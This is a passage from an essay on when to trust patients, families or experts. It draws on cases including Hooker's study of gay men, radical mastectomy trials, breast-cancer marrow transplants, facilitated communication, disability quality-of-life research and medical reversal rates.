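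Hooker acknowledged the study's main limits. Her volunteers were not a random sample, and she had turned away five men from each group who seemed considerably disturbed, so the results can't show how common mental illness was among gay men. The two Rorschach experts gave the same rating to only 19 of the 60 men. If inkblots are a poor measure of adjustment, finding no difference between the groups means little. But Hooker was testing the psychiatric view that persistent homosexuality in an adult was a symptom of severe emotional disorder. Both experts rated the same 14 gay men above average on a test that psychiatrists themselves trusted, which was enough to contradict that view.

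American psychiatrists mostly ignored her study and other research on people outside clinics until activists disrupted their annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. The association responded with panels at which two of the activists, Frank Kameny and Barbara Gittings, explained what the diagnosis did to people. In 1972 a gay psychiatrist, John Fryer, joined them in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous" because he had good reason to fear for his career. *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality* attributes the review that followed to these protests rather than to any single discovery.

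Robert Spitzer, who chaired the subcommittee studying the question, compared homosexuality with the other conditions in the manual. Almost all the others regularly caused distress or made it harder for people to function socially, while homosexuality did not. The association's trustees removed it from the manual on 15 December 1973. Psychoanalysts who objected petitioned for a vote of the whole membership. In 1974, 58% of about 10,000 voters upheld the decision. The losing side complained that a vote cannot decide science, but Drescher points out that they had requested the vote themselves.

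The complaint applies better to the Milan congress, which voted on a question of fact. The psychiatrists were voting partly on what "disorder" should mean, which no experiment can settle. Hooker's findings mattered because they undermined the factual belief that had made the old classification seem obvious.

The manual kept a replacement diagnosis for people who were distressed by their attraction to their own sex and wanted to change it. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height were mentally ill too. The association dropped the last version in 1987, thirty years after Hooker's paper.

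### Changing orientation, and the Supreme Court

Some gay people wanted to become heterosexual, and some said they had succeeded. Spitzer interviewed 200 people who reported some change, and in 2001 he told the association that therapy could work for some highly motivated people. The study, which he published in 2003, attracted attention largely because of what he had done in 1973. In a 2012 letter to the journal, Spitzer disowned his conclusion about therapy. He wrote that there had been "no way to determine if the participants' accounts of change were valid", and that his reasons for ruling out self-deception or lying had been unconvincing. He apologised to gay people, particularly anyone who had wasted time and energy on therapy because of his study.

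It is consistent to believe deaf adults about oral schools and doubt Spitzer's volunteers. The deaf petitioners reported that they could not follow what people said to them, which anyone could check by talking to them. When a man says that his attractions have changed, his marriage or his place in his church may depend on its being true, and an interviewer has nothing to compare his answer with. People who say that the therapy left them ashamed and depressed are also reporting on themselves. They know at first hand that they are depressed, although they could be mistaken about the cause.

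By 2019 Colorado and 25 other states had banned licensed professionals from trying to change the sexual orientation or gender identity of minors. Kaley Chiles, a Colorado counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the ban as it applied to her. She said she helped clients, including minors, with their own goals. Some were content with their orientation, and others wanted to reduce unwanted attractions. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) sided with her in *Chiles v. Salazar*. *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban* (Howe, 2026) reports that the vote was eight to one and that the justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a stricter test.

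Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, argued that states cannot rely on professional consensus to decide what counsellors may say, because that consensus "is not static; it evolves and always has". His main example was the old diagnosis of homosexuality. He wrote that courts following Colorado's reasoning would probably have upheld a 1950s law that stopped counsellors from affirming gay clients. Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the result because Colorado had taken one side of a debate. Its law let a counsellor help a gay teenager accept his orientation but not try to change it, and she thought the reverse law would be just as unconstitutional. She added that a law regulating what doctors and counsellors say without favouring a viewpoint would raise a harder question.

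Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, citing the American Psychological Association's finding of no evidence that therapy in childhood can alter adult sexual orientation, and former patients' accounts of lasting harm. She argued that every standard of care reflects what experts believe at the time, and that the legislature can change the law if experts change their minds. Patients cannot work through the medical literature themselves. Nobody doubts that a state may stop a dietician from telling an anorexic patient to eat less, even though that rule also restricts speech.

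The Court did not decide whether the therapy works. Gorsuch's historical argument does not help answer that question, because the consensus about anorexia could change too, and the argument gives no reason to distrust one consensus more than the other. It is stronger as a warning against silencing dissenters, since a profession that never hears them will be slow to find its mistakes. Jackson replied that professionals argue about treatments in papers, speeches and research, all of which Colorado had left alone. The events of 1973 partly support her. A law about therapy sessions would not have stopped Hooker from publishing her study or Kameny and Gittings from speaking at a conference, but it would have deprived gay patients of the few therapists willing to tell them that they were not ill.

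Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* accuses the Court of inconsistency. In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the Court let a state restrict gender-affirming treatment for minors even though the treatment was safe and effective according to most medical opinion. The majority's defenders can answer that *Skrmetti* was about drugs and *Chiles* was about speech. That difference matters in constitutional law, but it has nothing to do with the quality of the medical evidence.

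### Radical mastectomy

William Halsted, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins, developed his operation for breast cancer in the 1880s. He removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit, all in one piece. He believed that the disease spread from the tumour through the lymph vessels to the nearest nodes, and only later to the rest of the body. If so, a surgeon who cut widely enough could remove the cancer before it spread further. In 1894 he reported on 50 patients. The cancer had returned at the site of the operation in only three of them, whereas leading European surgeons had reported such recurrences in more than half of their patients.

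Recurrence in the chest was a proxy for survival, which was what patients cared about. A woman could have no trace of cancer near the scar and still die of it in her liver or bones. Many of Halsted's patients did, but his operation remained the standard American treatment into the 1970s. It left women with a hollow chest and often a swollen arm and stiff shoulder. Surgeons usually did the biopsy and mastectomy under a single anaesthetic, so a woman went to sleep without knowing whether she had cancer or whether she would still have her breast when she woke.

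Rose Kushner, a journalist in Maryland, found a lump in 1974. She wanted only a biopsy, then time to think, and had to ask nearly twenty surgeons before one agreed. When the biopsy showed cancer, she travelled to Buffalo for an operation that spared her chest muscles. Later that year she heard that Betty Ford, the president's wife, was about to have a biopsy and possible mastectomy in one session. She telephoned the White House to argue for two sessions, and an aide told her the president had already made his decision. In 1975 Kushner published a book about breast cancer treatment and set up an advice centre for patients. In 1979 she was the only member without medical training on a National Institutes of Health panel that recommended a smaller operation in place of Halsted's. She also persuaded the panel to endorse separating the biopsy from the surgery.

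Kushner made two kinds of claim. She argued that a woman should know her diagnosis before deciding what to do about it. This was a claim about who should choose, and no survival figures could refute it. She also argued that a smaller operation was just as safe, which was a claim about survival. Neither her own recovery nor a surgeon's living patients could show whether it was true.

Bernard Fisher, a surgeon in Pittsburgh, suspected that cancer cells often enter the bloodstream early, so taking more tissue from the chest would make little difference. The trial he led, NSABP B-04, began in 1971 and randomly assigned women to treatments. The 1,079 women with no sign of cancer in the armpit on examination had Halsted's operation, removal of the breast alone followed by radiation, or removal of the breast alone, with surgeons taking the lymph nodes later only if cancer appeared in them. The 586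 women with signs of cancer in the armpit had either Halsted's operation or removal of the breast followed by radiation.

*Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing radical mastectomy, total mastectomy* (2002) found no significant difference in survival. It reports hazard ratios, which divide the death rate after the smaller operation by the death rate after Halsted's, so 1 means no difference.

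| Women in the trial | Smaller treatment | Hazard ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of cancer in the armpit | Breast removal alone | 1.03 | 0.87 to 1.23 |
| No sign of cancer in the armpit | Breast removal and radiation | 1.08 | 0.91 to 1.28 |
| Signs of cancer in the armpit | Breast removal and radiation | 1.06 | 0.89 to 1.27 |

The confidence intervals are wide enough that Halsted's operation could have a small advantage, of a few percentage points according to the report, but his theory predicted a large one. Among women with no outward sign of spread, pathologists found cancer in the removed nodes of about 40%. Because the women were assigned to treatments at random, roughly the same share of those who had only the breast removed must still have had cancer in their nodes after surgery. If the disease spread as Halsted thought, many more women in that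 group should have died.

Santiago (2002) explains in *Twenty-Year Follow-up of a Randomized Trial Comparing Total Mastectomy, Lumpectomy* that B-04 led to a second trial, B-06. B-06 tested lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour and some tissue around it. Women who had a lumpectomy lived as long as women who lost the whole breast. A Montreal surgeon turned out to have falsified some of the records he sent to Fisher's group, but the result held when statisticians left out all his patients.

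About eighty years passed between Halsted's report and the first results of B-04, although nothing about the trial required modern technology. Surgeons who were certain that the radical operation saved lives didn't test it because they thought it would be wrong to assign women at random to anything less.

### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

In the 1980s oncologists knew that higher doses of chemotherapy shrank more tumours, but very high doses also destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood cells. Doctors treating breast cancer therefore took out some of a patient's marrow, gave her a dose that would otherwise have killed her, and put the marrow back. Testing Treatments, a guide to medical research for the public, points out that marrow transplants were already an established treatment for blood cancers, but only because those cancers are in the marrow. Using transplants for breast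 cancer depended on a different idea, which nobody had tested.

Early results looked good. In one registry of 640 women whose cancer had spread, 32% were alive three years later and their disease had not advanced. But the women who had transplants tended to be younger and fitter than most patients, and doctors often chose those whose tumours had already shrunk with ordinary chemotherapy. Many of them would have done better than average without a transplant.

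Insurers refused to pay, saying the treatment was experimental. In Oncology NEWS International's *The breast cancer HDCT/transplant debacle*, Richard Rettig, who co-wrote a history of the episode, describes what happened next. Newspapers ran stories about middle-aged mothers whose insurers were denying them a last chance in order to save money. Patients sued, and in 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million against a health plan that had refused to cover a transplant for Nelene Fox, who had since died. Several state legislatures passed laws requiring insurers to pay.

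Rettig stresses that oncologists had endorsed the treatment long before anyone had evaluated it thoroughly, and that many told women it was their best hope, so it would be unfair to say that patients overruled doctors. The insurers were right that the evidence was weak, but they stood to save a lot of money by saying so, and few people believed them.

Researchers began randomised trials but had trouble recruiting. A woman who could get the transplant from her own doctor had little reason to join a study that might give her ordinary chemotherapy instead. Results from five studies came out together in 1999. California Healthline's *BREAST CANCER* reported that three found no significant difference from conventional treatment. One found that relapses came later but women lived no longer, and one found a substantial gain in survival.

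The study that found a gain came from Werner Bezwoda in Johannesburg. Investigators found serious misconduct in it, and the American Society of Clinical Oncology then audited an earlier trial of his, the first randomised trial to favour transplants for advanced breast cancer. Oncology NEWS International's *Bezwoda 1985 Breast Cancer Transplant Study Fraudulent* describes the audit, though the trial report was published in 1995, not 1985. The auditors searched more than 15,000 patient records for the 90 women in the trial and found 61 of them. Only 27 files had enough detail to judge eligibility, and 18 of those women were clearly ineligible. There were no consent forms, and Bezwoda had apparently written the trial protocol years after publishing the results. He had reported that the treatment killed nobody, but the auditors found at least three deaths that it might have caused. Both of his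 co-authors said they learned that their names were on the paper only around the time it was published.

Bezwoda's study came from one team, whereas the Montreal surgeon's false records were a small part of a trial at many hospitals. Without Bezwoda's study, little randomised evidence for a survival benefit remained. Susan G. Komen, a breast cancer charity, summarises a review of six trials with 850 women whose cancer had spread. Those who had high-dose treatment went longer without their disease getting worse, but they did not live longer overall, and more of them died from the treatment. *Breast Cancer Treatment Faulted*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported on two large trials in 2003 in which the treatment delayed relapse in some women but did not improve overall survival. By then few women were having the procedure, but about 30,000 had already had it. According to Testing Treatments,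 it killed up to five in every hundred.

Patients still had a choice to make after the trials. Zepf, in *Tips from Other Journals*, weighed a ten-point improvement in five-year survival without relapse, which only one trial had found, against a 0.9% to 4.6% risk of dying from the transplant, and called it a tough call. A woman who knew those figures might reasonably have chosen the transplant to gain more time without a relapse. But most of the women who demanded it in the 1990s wanted to live longer, and the transplant did not extend their lives. If they had known that, they would probably have preferred ordinary chemotherapy.

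### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand, wrist or arm of someone who cannot speak while that person points to letters or types. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Melbourne in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen, a professor of education at Syracuse University, introduced it to the United States around 1990. Many users had autism, and professionals had often judged them to have severe intellectual disabilities. With a facilitator, they seemed to write fluent sentences, do schoolwork at their age level and tell their parents for the first time that they loved them.

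Biklen argued that autism made it hard for these people to control their movements, and that professionals had mistaken this for a lack of understanding. The argument was not absurd, since experts had often underestimated disabled people, including deaf children. Schools and clinics across the country adopted the method. Sceptical psychologists noticed that some of the typists did not look at the keyboard, and that many used words and spelling nobody had taught them. To families, these doubts sounded like the same prejudice disabled people had faced before.

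The dispute was unusually easy to settle because someone who is really typing can report things the facilitator does not know. In a message-passing test, a researcher shows the disabled person an object or picture that the facilitator can't see and asks them to type what it was. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues published a test of this kind from the O.D. Heck centre in Schenectady, New York, where staff used the method and expected it to pass. Twelve people with autism took part with nine facilitators. Each pair sat together, but each person could see only their own picture of an everyday object. The facilitator saw the same picture in some trials, a different one in others, and none in the rest.

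When the facilitator and the person typing had seen the same picture, some of the typed answers were correct. When the facilitator had seen a different picture or none, none of the twelve people typed the name of what they had seen. With different pictures, the typed answer often named the one that only the facilitator had seen. Defenders of the method said that tests made people anxious, or that autistic people had trouble finding words under pressure. Either could cause a wrong answer, but neither explains why people typed the names of pictures they had not seen.

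Facilitators were almost never lying. They were making small movements without noticing, much as people do with a Ouija board. In a later experiment, college students supported the hand of a woman they believed could not speak. She was in fact working with the researchers. Most of the students produced answers she could not have known, and many were sure she had typed them.

Janyce Boynton, a speech therapist in Maine, had typed with a sixteen-year-old girl who appeared to accuse her family of sexual abuse. The authorities removed the girl and her brother from their home. When the psychologist Howard Shane tested the pair, the answers matched what Boynton had seen, not what the girl had seen. Boynton accepted the result, gave up the method and later campaigned against it. Most facilitators who learned of such results did not do the same. In 1994, only about four years after the method reached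 the United States, the American Psychological Association concluded that it had no scientific support. Some families still use it, or versions in which the facilitator holds the letter board instead of the person's arm.

Parents and teachers used the typed messages to choose schools, friends and medical care for the person at the keyboard, believing that they were respecting that person's stated preferences. If the words were the facilitator's, parents and teachers were unknowingly overriding the person, and they had less reason to look for the person's own signs of pleasure or distress.

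### Who was in a position to know

Whether people's testimony was right depended a good deal on what it was about. A gay man with a steady job and a partner of six years, like one in Hooker's study, could tell that he was not severely disturbed. But neither a woman who felt well two years after a transplant nor her oncologist could tell how she would have felt without one, because finding that out takes a comparison group. Halsted's followers had the same problem when they credited the operation with every patient who lived, and long experience gave them more survivors but no comparison group.

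The quality of a test did not determine how quickly people acted on it. Psychiatrists took sixteen years to respond to Hooker's study, and protests influenced them more than her data did. Message-passing tests take an afternoon, but after three decades of them some families are still not persuaded. Hooker's result threatened a theory, while a failed message-passing test could take away the only conversations a mother had ever had with her son.

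These disputes are famous because somebody turned out to be badly wrong, so they are no guide to how often established treatments fail. They do show that no rule about whom to believe would have worked. Someone who always sided with patients and families would have supported the transplants and facilitated communication. Always siding with the doctors would have meant supporting Halsted's operation, the diagnosis of homosexuality and, because so many oncologists recommended them, the transplants too.

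## How well people judge their own wellbeing

Most people expect that a serious disability would make their lives miserable, but most people who have one say it hasn't. Doctors act on such expectations when they decide how hard to try to save an injured patient, and patients act on them when they refuse treatment. Researchers have therefore spent decades trying to work out whether people with disabilities or people without them are mistaken, and about what.

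### The disability paradox

In *Quality of life following spinal cord injury*, Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues (1994) asked emergency nurses, technicians and doctors at three trauma centres to imagine life after a severe spinal cord injury. They compared the 153 replies with answers from 128 people who had survived an injury high on the spinal cord, which can leave someone dependent on a ventilator and in need of round-the-clock care (Gerhart and Corbet). Only 18% of the staff thought they would be glad to be alive, but 92% of the survivors were. While 17% of the staff expected an average or better quality of life, 86% of the survivors reported one. Nearly half the staff said they would want either nothing done to save them or only pain relief.

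People with the worst outcomes may have died or ignored the survey, but the figure would fall from 92% to 18% only if, for every person who answered, about four others were missing from the survey and regretted surviving. The staff are probably pessimistic partly because they meet these patients on the worst day of their lives and seldom see them again, much as psychiatrists once met gay men only in the clinic.

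The puzzle gets its usual name from *The disability paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999), which was based on interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, which is a stricter standard than "average or better". The study had no comparison group of people without disabilities, so it can't show whether 54.3% is unusually low.

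Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, surveyed 714 American doctors in seven specialties, about 61% of those eligible. Of these doctors, 82.4% rated the quality of life of people with significant disability as "a little worse" or "a lot worse" than that of other people. Doctors who had a disability or a disabled relative gave much the same answers as the rest. The question was about significant disability in general, so doctors might have answered differently about a specific condition such as blindness or serious mental illness. The survey also left out rehabilitation specialists, whose training might have given them a different view.

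The survey behind the 82.4% figure, which is often cited as proof of prejudice, did not include patients, and doctors who chose "a little worse" may be right about the average. According to *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education* (2025), disabled people rate their quality of life as high as other people do or slightly lower. *Health and Socio-Demographic Factors Affecting Happiness Among Korean Adults* (2025) describes their happiness and life satisfaction as significantly lower. An average gap could come from the disability itself, or from poverty, stigma and buildings without ramps.

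In the same article, Iezzoni and colleagues also cite interviews with patients whose doctors believed that nobody with a spinal cord injury can feel pain below the injury. These doctors refused to numb the skin for procedures such as a biopsy of the lower leg, and some of the patients were in excruciating pain. Other doctors assumed that disabled women with early breast cancer would care little about their appearance and would prefer mastectomy to a smaller operation. The doctors could easily have avoided both mistakes by asking their patients.

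### Bad forecasts or different scales

The gap could arise because outsiders predict badly. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists several well-known errors. People overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect their feelings, and they assume that their future tastes will resemble their present ones. Someone imagining paralysis thinks about the wheelchair and forgets that they would still have friends, meals and television.

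Alternatively, the insiders' ratings could mislead because patients might want to please their carers, remember only the better moments, or mean something different by "good". Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tested some of these possibilities in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* by measuring moods as they happened. They recruited 49 people with kidney failure, who spent about three hours on a dialysis machine three times a week, and 49 healthy people of similar age, education, race and sex. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments. After each beep, they rated their mood just before it from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). They also estimated their average mood in other circumstances.

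| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

Healthy people predicted that they would be unhappy on average if they were on dialysis, but dialysis patients' moods were clearly positive and not significantly different from the healthy group's. The study was too small to rule out a difference in mood of less than about 0.2. Only 35% of eligible patients took part, but many of those who declined filled in a short questionnaire, and their average mood was similar to the participants'. The patients did not exaggerate how good their moods had been, since what they remembered matched what they had recorded.

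The patients knew how they felt, but they overestimated how much happier they would have been if their kidneys had never failed. They estimated 1.16, while healthy people of similar age and background averaged only 0.83. This is a serious limit on self-knowledge, because patients choosing between treatments have usually experienced life with only one of them.

Measuring moods at random moments removes errors of memory, but it cannot show whether patients and healthy people mean the same thing by "very pleasant". When a person's standards change, researchers call it recalibration. *Response shifting* (2026), a synthesis of 14 interview studies, reports that ten found signs of it. For example, patients compared themselves with people in poorer health or lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. Recalibration can also hide improvement. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*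 describes newly disabled patients who reported no gain in quality of life as they recovered from surgery, possibly because they also came to expect more of themselves.

Riis and colleagues report that in their earlier work the gap grew when the points on the scale had precise meanings. If recalibration explained the gap, it should have shrunk. They add that the gap persisted on scales that patients cannot recalibrate, citing early results from a project that Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues later published in *Are They Really That Happy?* Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people in chronic pain rate pain more harshly than others do. They had predicted this, because pain has no outward sign and outsiders easily underestimate it. If patients simply rated any familiar condition more generously, people in chronic pain should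 have rated pain less harshly.

Surveys that follow the same people for years find less recovery than the dialysis study did. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) found that people who became disabled recovered considerably, but only by about 30% to 50%, depending on severity. On those figures, outsiders are right to expect a lasting loss but wrong about its size. Some conditions may also be easier to get used to than others, since a dialysis patient, for example, can still work, travel a little and see friends.

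Insiders and outsiders may also be answering different questions. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, disputes Albrecht and Devlieger's view that people balance the good against the bad when they rate their lives. It argues that they treat the disability as a fact of life and report the good things they still experience. Constant pain or being unable to communicate lowers their ratings because it prevents those experiences. A doctor who scores patients by what they can no longer do is measuring their health, and could do so accurately without learning how well their lives are going.

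Forecasting errors therefore explain much of the gap, at least for dialysis, and recalibration probably explains less. Neither addresses the suspicion that patients really are content, but only because they have learned to want too little.

### Adaptive preferences

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), an influential book on adaptive preferences, takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's wants shift without his noticing because the grapes are out of reach, not because he has learned anything about them. Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as Stoics did, and he sees no reason to distrust their contentment.

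Amartya Sen made a similar argument against measuring poverty by how satisfied people are. One of his examples is a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Sen thought this was because women whose needs had always come last had stopped thinking of their health as something to complain about, not because they were healthier.

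Martha Nussbaum concluded that governments need a standard other than satisfaction, and proposed a list of capabilities that everyone should have, such as being able to live in good health, move about safely and take part in politics. People are free not to use these capabilities, as when someone with plenty of food chooses to fast. Nussbaum can therefore say that a contented woman without clean water lacks something important, while opposing any attempt to make her live differently once she has it.

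*Livelihoods, well-being, and decision-making among women in the Mid-Himalayan region of Uttarakhand* (2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 580 women. About 83% were satisfied or very satisfied with their lives, although they had very little economic autonomy. Nearly 97% rated their health as the same as usual or better, but according to the study, years of hard physical work may have shaped their idea of "usual". That could well be true, but a single survey can't show whether a woman has given up hoping for independence or has considered it and cares more about other things.

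The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that we shouldn't dismiss disabled people's contentment as mere adjustment to what they cannot have. Everyone adjusts in this way, and most people do not spend their lives regretting that they can't fly. We call an adjustment suspect only when we already believe the person is missing something they need. In Sen's example there are separate grounds for that belief, since hunger and untreated illness kill people. But people disagree about whether disability is bad in itself, so we can't assume that it is and then use that assumption to discount what disabled people say about it. A psychiatrist in 1960 who assumed that homosexuality was an illness could have dismissed every contented man in Hooker's study in the same way.

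Someone can accept Barnes's view and still think that becoming disabled is often terrible. Losing the use of one's legs can wreck a career and a marriage, even if people who have never walked live just as well as others. But Barnes's reply is weaker for conditions with separate evidence of harm, such as chronic pain, which people who have it rate as worse than outsiders do.

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), keeps the idea of adaptive preferences but draws a different conclusion from it. A woman who eats less so that her husband can eat more may understand her situation perfectly. If his wages feed the children, she is choosing the best of her poor options. Khader calls a preference adaptive in the worrying sense when it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, bad conditions produced it, and the person would probably change it under better ones.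 Outsiders can suspect that a woman's preference is adaptive in this sense, but they have to find out by talking to her and improving her options.

A colostomy diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. Surgeons can sometimes reverse it, so some patients can compare life with and without one. *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006) surveyed 195 patients, including 100 whose colostomies had been reversed. It used a time trade-off, which asks how many years of life someone would give up to be free of a condition. Former patients rated life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did. Current patients may have adapted to having no alternative, but former patients may also have remembered the experience as worse than it was, so even people who have lived both ways may not compare them fairly.

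### Disqualifying the witness

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice about who a speaker is leads a hearer to believe them less than they deserve. Fricker's main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury will not believe a black defendant despite the evidence. A doctor who learned from a bad textbook that paralysed legs feel nothing has made an honest mistake, but a doctor who hears the patient cry out and still trusts the textbook may be committing an injustice. According to *Have Almost Fifty Years Of Disability Civil Rights Laws Achieved Equitable Care?*, clinicians may assume that people with hearing loss have low intelligence and may disrespect their views, treatment that the deaf adults who petitioned against oralism would have recognised.

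Prejudice about a condition is hardest to correct when the condition itself is treated as a reason to disbelieve the people who have it. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of 39 studies, reports that adults with Down syndrome rated their lives higher than their caregivers did. It suggests that their "limited range of experiences" may leave them little to compare their lives with. That could be true of some of them. But if low ratings are taken as evidence that life with Down syndrome is bad, and high ratings are dismissed as ignorance, no rating could count in its favour. Researchers need evidence beyond the disputed rating itself. They could check, for example, whether adults with Down syndrome who have jobs, friends and homes of their own rate their lives lower than those who have spent their lives in one institution.

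Asking a relative instead does not solve the problem. *Does who responds matter?* (2025) found that people were 4.48 times more likely to be classed as disabled by a standard set of survey questions when someone else answered for them. Part of the difference must be because people with severe disabilities more often need someone to answer for them. People may also understate their own difficulties out of stigma, according to the study, so neither set of answers is simply correct.

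The bioethicist Anita Ho argues for epistemic humility about disability. Doctors know a great deal about impairments, and patients depend on that knowledge, so both can easily assume that doctors also know what living with an impairment is like. Ho asks professionals to recognise the limits of their expertise and to treat patients as having knowledge of their own. This does not mean accepting a patient's guess about whether a tumour will grow. *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care* (2025) points out that a treatment can work physically and still leave someone unable to do what gives their life meaning, so doctors cannot avoid the subject of quality of life. Only the patient, or someone who knows them well, can say what gives the patient's life meaning.

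### Anorexia

People with anorexia nervosa restrict their food until they are dangerously thin, and often insist that they are well. Their doctors reply that the denial is a symptom. Doctors have plenty of separate evidence that these patients are ill, although the reply looks like the same circular argument. They can measure a patient's weight, heart rhythm and blood salts, and anorexia has one of the highest death rates of any mental illness. Starvation also affects thinking in people who never had an eating disorder. When Ancel Keys underfed 36 healthy volunteers in Minnesota for six months in 1945, many became depressed, withdrawn and obsessed with food.

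But when Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed young women with anorexia in Britain, most understood the facts about their illness and its risks, though some said that being thin mattered more to them than staying alive. Soft paternalism allows others to correct a factual mistake, and these patients had not made one. To justify treating them against their will, a doctor has to argue that the value they place on thinness came from the illness and is not really their own. Many patients support that argument somewhat when they describe the anorexia as a voice or an intruder, but others regard it as part of who they are.

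Angela Guarda and colleagues (2007) asked 139 patients entering hospital for eating disorders whether they needed to be there, and asked again two weeks later. Of the 46 who at first said they did not, 20 had changed their minds. This is evidence that refusals can be temporary, and that some patients come to share their doctors' view once they start eating. But the other 26 had not changed their minds. The patients were also still in hospital, where agreeing with the staff might bring more freedom or an earlier discharge.

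### Thanks after the event

Gerald Dworkin suggested in 1972 that parents may restrict their children partly because the children will later come to welcome it. By the same reasoning, overriding an adult's choice is easier to defend if that person later endorses it. But a treatment can produce the endorsement as well as the benefit. Thorough enough brainwashing would leave its victims grateful, and a school that taught deaf children to be ashamed of signing might do the same.

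A person's later endorsement of their treatment therefore means more when they are free of whoever treated them, have met people who chose differently, and still hold the same view years afterwards. It also helps if they can cite something others can check. A former patient who says "I was too ill to read, and now I have finished my degree" offers better evidence than one who says only that the doctors were right.

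Later rejection is usually stronger evidence than later thanks. People have many reasons to accept a treatment they went through. They may love the parents who chose it, or be unable to bear the thought that years of effort were wasted. Those who condemn the treatment do so despite these pressures. There are exceptions, because a community of former patients can pressure its members to be angry.

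Endorsement can also conflict with an earlier refusal. Someone might leave written instructions refusing treatment if they ever become severely disabled, as nearly half of Gerhart's emergency staff might have done. *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness* (2025), a review about unconscious or barely conscious patients, reports the philosopher Graham's argument that such past wishes may not serve the patient's present interests, because healthy people overestimate how much disability would harm their happiness. The argument has some force when a patient has recovered enough to say they are glad to be alive. But if a patient will never be able to communicate, accepting it would let others set aside the only wishes the patient expressed about treatment.

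### The group and its members

Organisations of disabled people, patients or gay people know things that no single member does, such as how a treatment tends to turn out after twenty years. But their members are not representative, because people who are isolated, very ill or unable to communicate seldom join, and those who are content with what professionals did for them may see no reason to.

Members can also disagree with their own organisations. In 2019 a Quebec judge ruled in favour of Jean Truchon, who had cerebral palsy, and Nicole Gladu, who had post-polio syndrome. Both wanted the right to an assisted death, although neither was close to dying. Dozens of disability organisations urged the government to appeal. They feared the ruling would signal to disabled people that their lives were not worth living, and argued that many people ask to die because they lack decent support at home.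 Truchon had lost the use of his one working arm and moved into an institution, so the argument may have applied to him. But it is an adaptive-preference argument, and disabled people have good reason to be wary of those. The organisations had a strong claim to be heard on how the law would affect disabled people in general, but a much weaker claim to know whether Truchon's own life was worth living to him.

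A newly paralysed patient who asks to die may never have met anyone living with the same injury. Survivors can tell that patient things surgeons don't know. In one group of survivors, 92% were glad to be alive. The other 8% had the same kind of injury, and nobody can tell a new patient in advance which group they will join.

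## Telling a weak consensus from a strong one

A mother choosing a school for her deaf son in 1890 knew that most experts agreed and some people objected, but Reuben Conrad's study of reading was almost ninety years away. A woman with breast cancer in 1950 was in the same position, because Bernard Fisher's trial had not yet been done. Anyone judging a consensus today also has to do so without the studies that will come later, so it would help to know whether the mistaken consensuses looked different from the sound ones at the time.

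### How often established practices fail

The best counts of how often accepted practices fail when tested come from medicine. In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad and colleagues (2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading medical journal and found 363 that tested a practice doctors already used. In 146 of these (40.2%), the practice did no better than a lesser treatment, which they call a reversal. Another 138 (38.0%) confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

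Later counts are lower. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 1,644 trials of established practices, or about 24%. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, which covers leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, reports 64 reversals among 495 such trials, or 13%.

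These figures don't mean that 40%, or even 13%, of what doctors do is useless. Steven Novella, a neurologist who edits the website Science-Based Medicine, points out that researchers usually test an established practice because somebody already doubts it, and that leading journals may prefer to publish reversals. Nobody runs a trial to see whether insulin helps people with type 1 diabetes. Many practices are never retested. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* cites a review of 158 intensive care practices, which found that researchers had tried to repeat the original findings for only 66. For more than half of those 66, the new results did not match the old ones.

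But a practice can also go untested because its supporters are too confident to allow a test, as Halsted's supporters were for about eighty years. The failure rate among all established practices is probably well below 40%, but we can't tell from these counts how far below.

*Evidence reversals in primary care research*, by Ruchon, Grad and colleagues, examined how often good trials turn out to be wrong. It took 408 trials that reviewers had selected as valid and relevant to family doctors, and checked the evidence on the same questions 12 to 17 years later. Newer evidence contradicted only 35 of them (9%), and about half of those had made the treatment look worse than it was. The true figure may be a little higher, because trials also counted as "not reversed" if nobody had studied the question again.

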